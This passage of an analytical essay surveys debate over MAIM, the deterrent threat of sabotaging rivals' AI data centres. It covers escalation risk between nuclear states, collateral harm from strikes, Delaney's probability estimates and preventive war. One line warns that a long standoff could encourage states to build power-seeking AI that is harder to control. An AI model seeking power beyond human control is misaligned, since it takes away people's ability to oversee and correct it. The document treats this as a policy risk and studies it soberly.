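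Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify. A delay could be valuable if governments used it for safety research or negotiation. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a long standoff might encourage states to build AI that seeks power over their rivals, and that such AI could be harder to control. They remain undecided about deterrence and prefer cooperation.

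Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, when a state makes advanced chips or concentrates them in large data centres. Foreign governments can observe both more easily than they can observe a model's behaviour. But the rule would also block harmless and useful AI, and states would have to agree to it before they had clear evidence of the danger.

### Escalation between nuclear states

Fear of retaliation may deter a state from sabotaging a rival's AI programme. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that Chinese leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk a nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this fear by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, though that would be dangerous.

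Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the larger version of the threat with conventional weapons, since each has hundreds of AI-related targets on its territory. The proponents have a smaller number of large data centres in mind. Both could be right about current capabilities, because wrecking one training run is far easier than wrecking a country's AI industry.

Misunderstandings could cause escalation even if neither side wanted it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a country that fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous system there. It might make this mistake because the rival has begun hiding its research. The country might have chosen a cyberattack instead if it had thought one would work.

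Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the gradual steps remedy this by letting each side show what it cannot accept before anyone fires a missile. They reject the RAND critics' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", and say that the bid for total dominance is the real aggression. Yet a government that sincerely thinks it is building AI for medicine or for its own defence will not see its project as a bid for dominance, so threatening sabotage creates the same security dilemma as building new missiles.

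Russia may be the hardest country to deter by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that countries with weak AI programmes might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's models. Such a country has little AI of its own to lose, so a threat to sabotage its data centres would hardly restrain it. The United States would have to deter it by other means, including nuclear weapons.

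Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole sequence, using a Chinese threat against an American project:

| Step | Estimated probability, if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But the second step already includes that delay, so on these figures the chance of that delay is 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. In the remaining 17% of cases, China attacks and the attacks work, but the United States does not back down. The estimates are one person's judgment, but they show that a threat could slow AI and still fail as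 deterrence.

### Collateral damage from attacks on data centres

Data centres employ few people for their size, so a missile strike at night might kill few people on site. Losing the centre's services could do much more harm. *Data Center Warfare*, from the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute, considers a future in which much of a country's economic activity depends on a few dozen enormous sites. Suppose an attack kills 20 workers and shuts down software that hospitals serving five million people rely on. If the disruption raises each person's risk of death by one in 50,000, it kills another 100 people.

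The attacker would struggle to estimate that figure beforehand. It would have to know which hospitals, banks and emergency services used the site, whether they had working backups and how quickly they could switch to them. Even the data centre's owner might not know all of this, because its direct customers sell services to others.

Building data centres in remote places, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would protect people nearby from blast and fire, but not people far away who depend on the computers. Delaney's version would also keep data centres separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney also mention a possible agreement to make the infrastructure for developing AI more specialised. If a site only trained new models, destroying it would not interrupt a hospital's work. But companies save money by using the same chips for training and for serving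 customers, and they would lose some of that flexibility.

Both measures could also make an attack more tempting. A leader who would hesitate to bomb a building in a city might be more willing to bomb an isolated one in a desert. Supporters of MAIM would count this as an advantage, since the threat would be more believable and an attack would be less likely to kill civilians. But if the threat failed to deter the rival, an attack would be more likely than without these measures, and the country attacked might not care that its cities had been avoided.

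Other ways of stopping AI would spread the harm more widely. Attacks on the power grid would affect everyone who uses it. Sabotage software could spread beyond its target, as NotPetya did. Destroying chip factories would also deprive the attacker's own companies of chips. At the extreme, Delaney considers a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse might set AI back by years but would also damage unrelated electronics.

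Military use of data centres adds the danger of entanglement. If a site both trained AI and processed intelligence or warning data, its owner might mistake an attack on the AI project for the start of a larger war. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is already closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack could look more aggressive than the attacker intended.

### Would fear of a rival's AI lead to preventive war?

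In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that states would soon fight a preventive war over AI: leaders did not believe in superintelligence, both sides had nuclear weapons, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. They thought the risk would rise if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

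RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that might tempt a state to fight, either to secure the benefits of AI for itself or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI covered a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Import AI's answer to whether the race makes war more likely was "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". In November 2025 a RAND newsletter described a related article on six ways AI could contribute to war, including shifts in the balance of power. According to the article, AI probably would not cause the next big war.

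Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM deters only if leaders already think advanced AI is dangerous enough to attack. Convincing them of this would make the threat more credible, but it would also strengthen the motive for preventive war. Leaving them unconvinced would keep things calmer for a while, but they might then discover the danger suddenly during a crisis.

Mazarr thinks the danger will seem less urgent because superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country gains complete control. On this view, the United States should promise not to attack China's AI, keep pace in the technology, and disperse and protect its data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour making AI systems more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear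 rivalry.

Resilience resembles a second-strike capability more closely than MAIM does, since an attacker would gain little from striking first. But it would also let a country keep working towards superintelligence after its rivals had lost the power to intervene. Resilience is therefore a good answer if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, but a much worse one if a short lead can suddenly become decisive.

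Public policy has not clearly moved towards either approach. In April 2025, Abecassis saw export controls but no threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still discussed attacks as a possibility, and found that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They describe an American government determined to win a race, and quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That determination is hard to reconcile with leaving American projects open to Chinese sabotage. Governments may be preparing such attacks in secret, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect of any competent cyber command, but these preparations cannot deter a rival that does not know about them.
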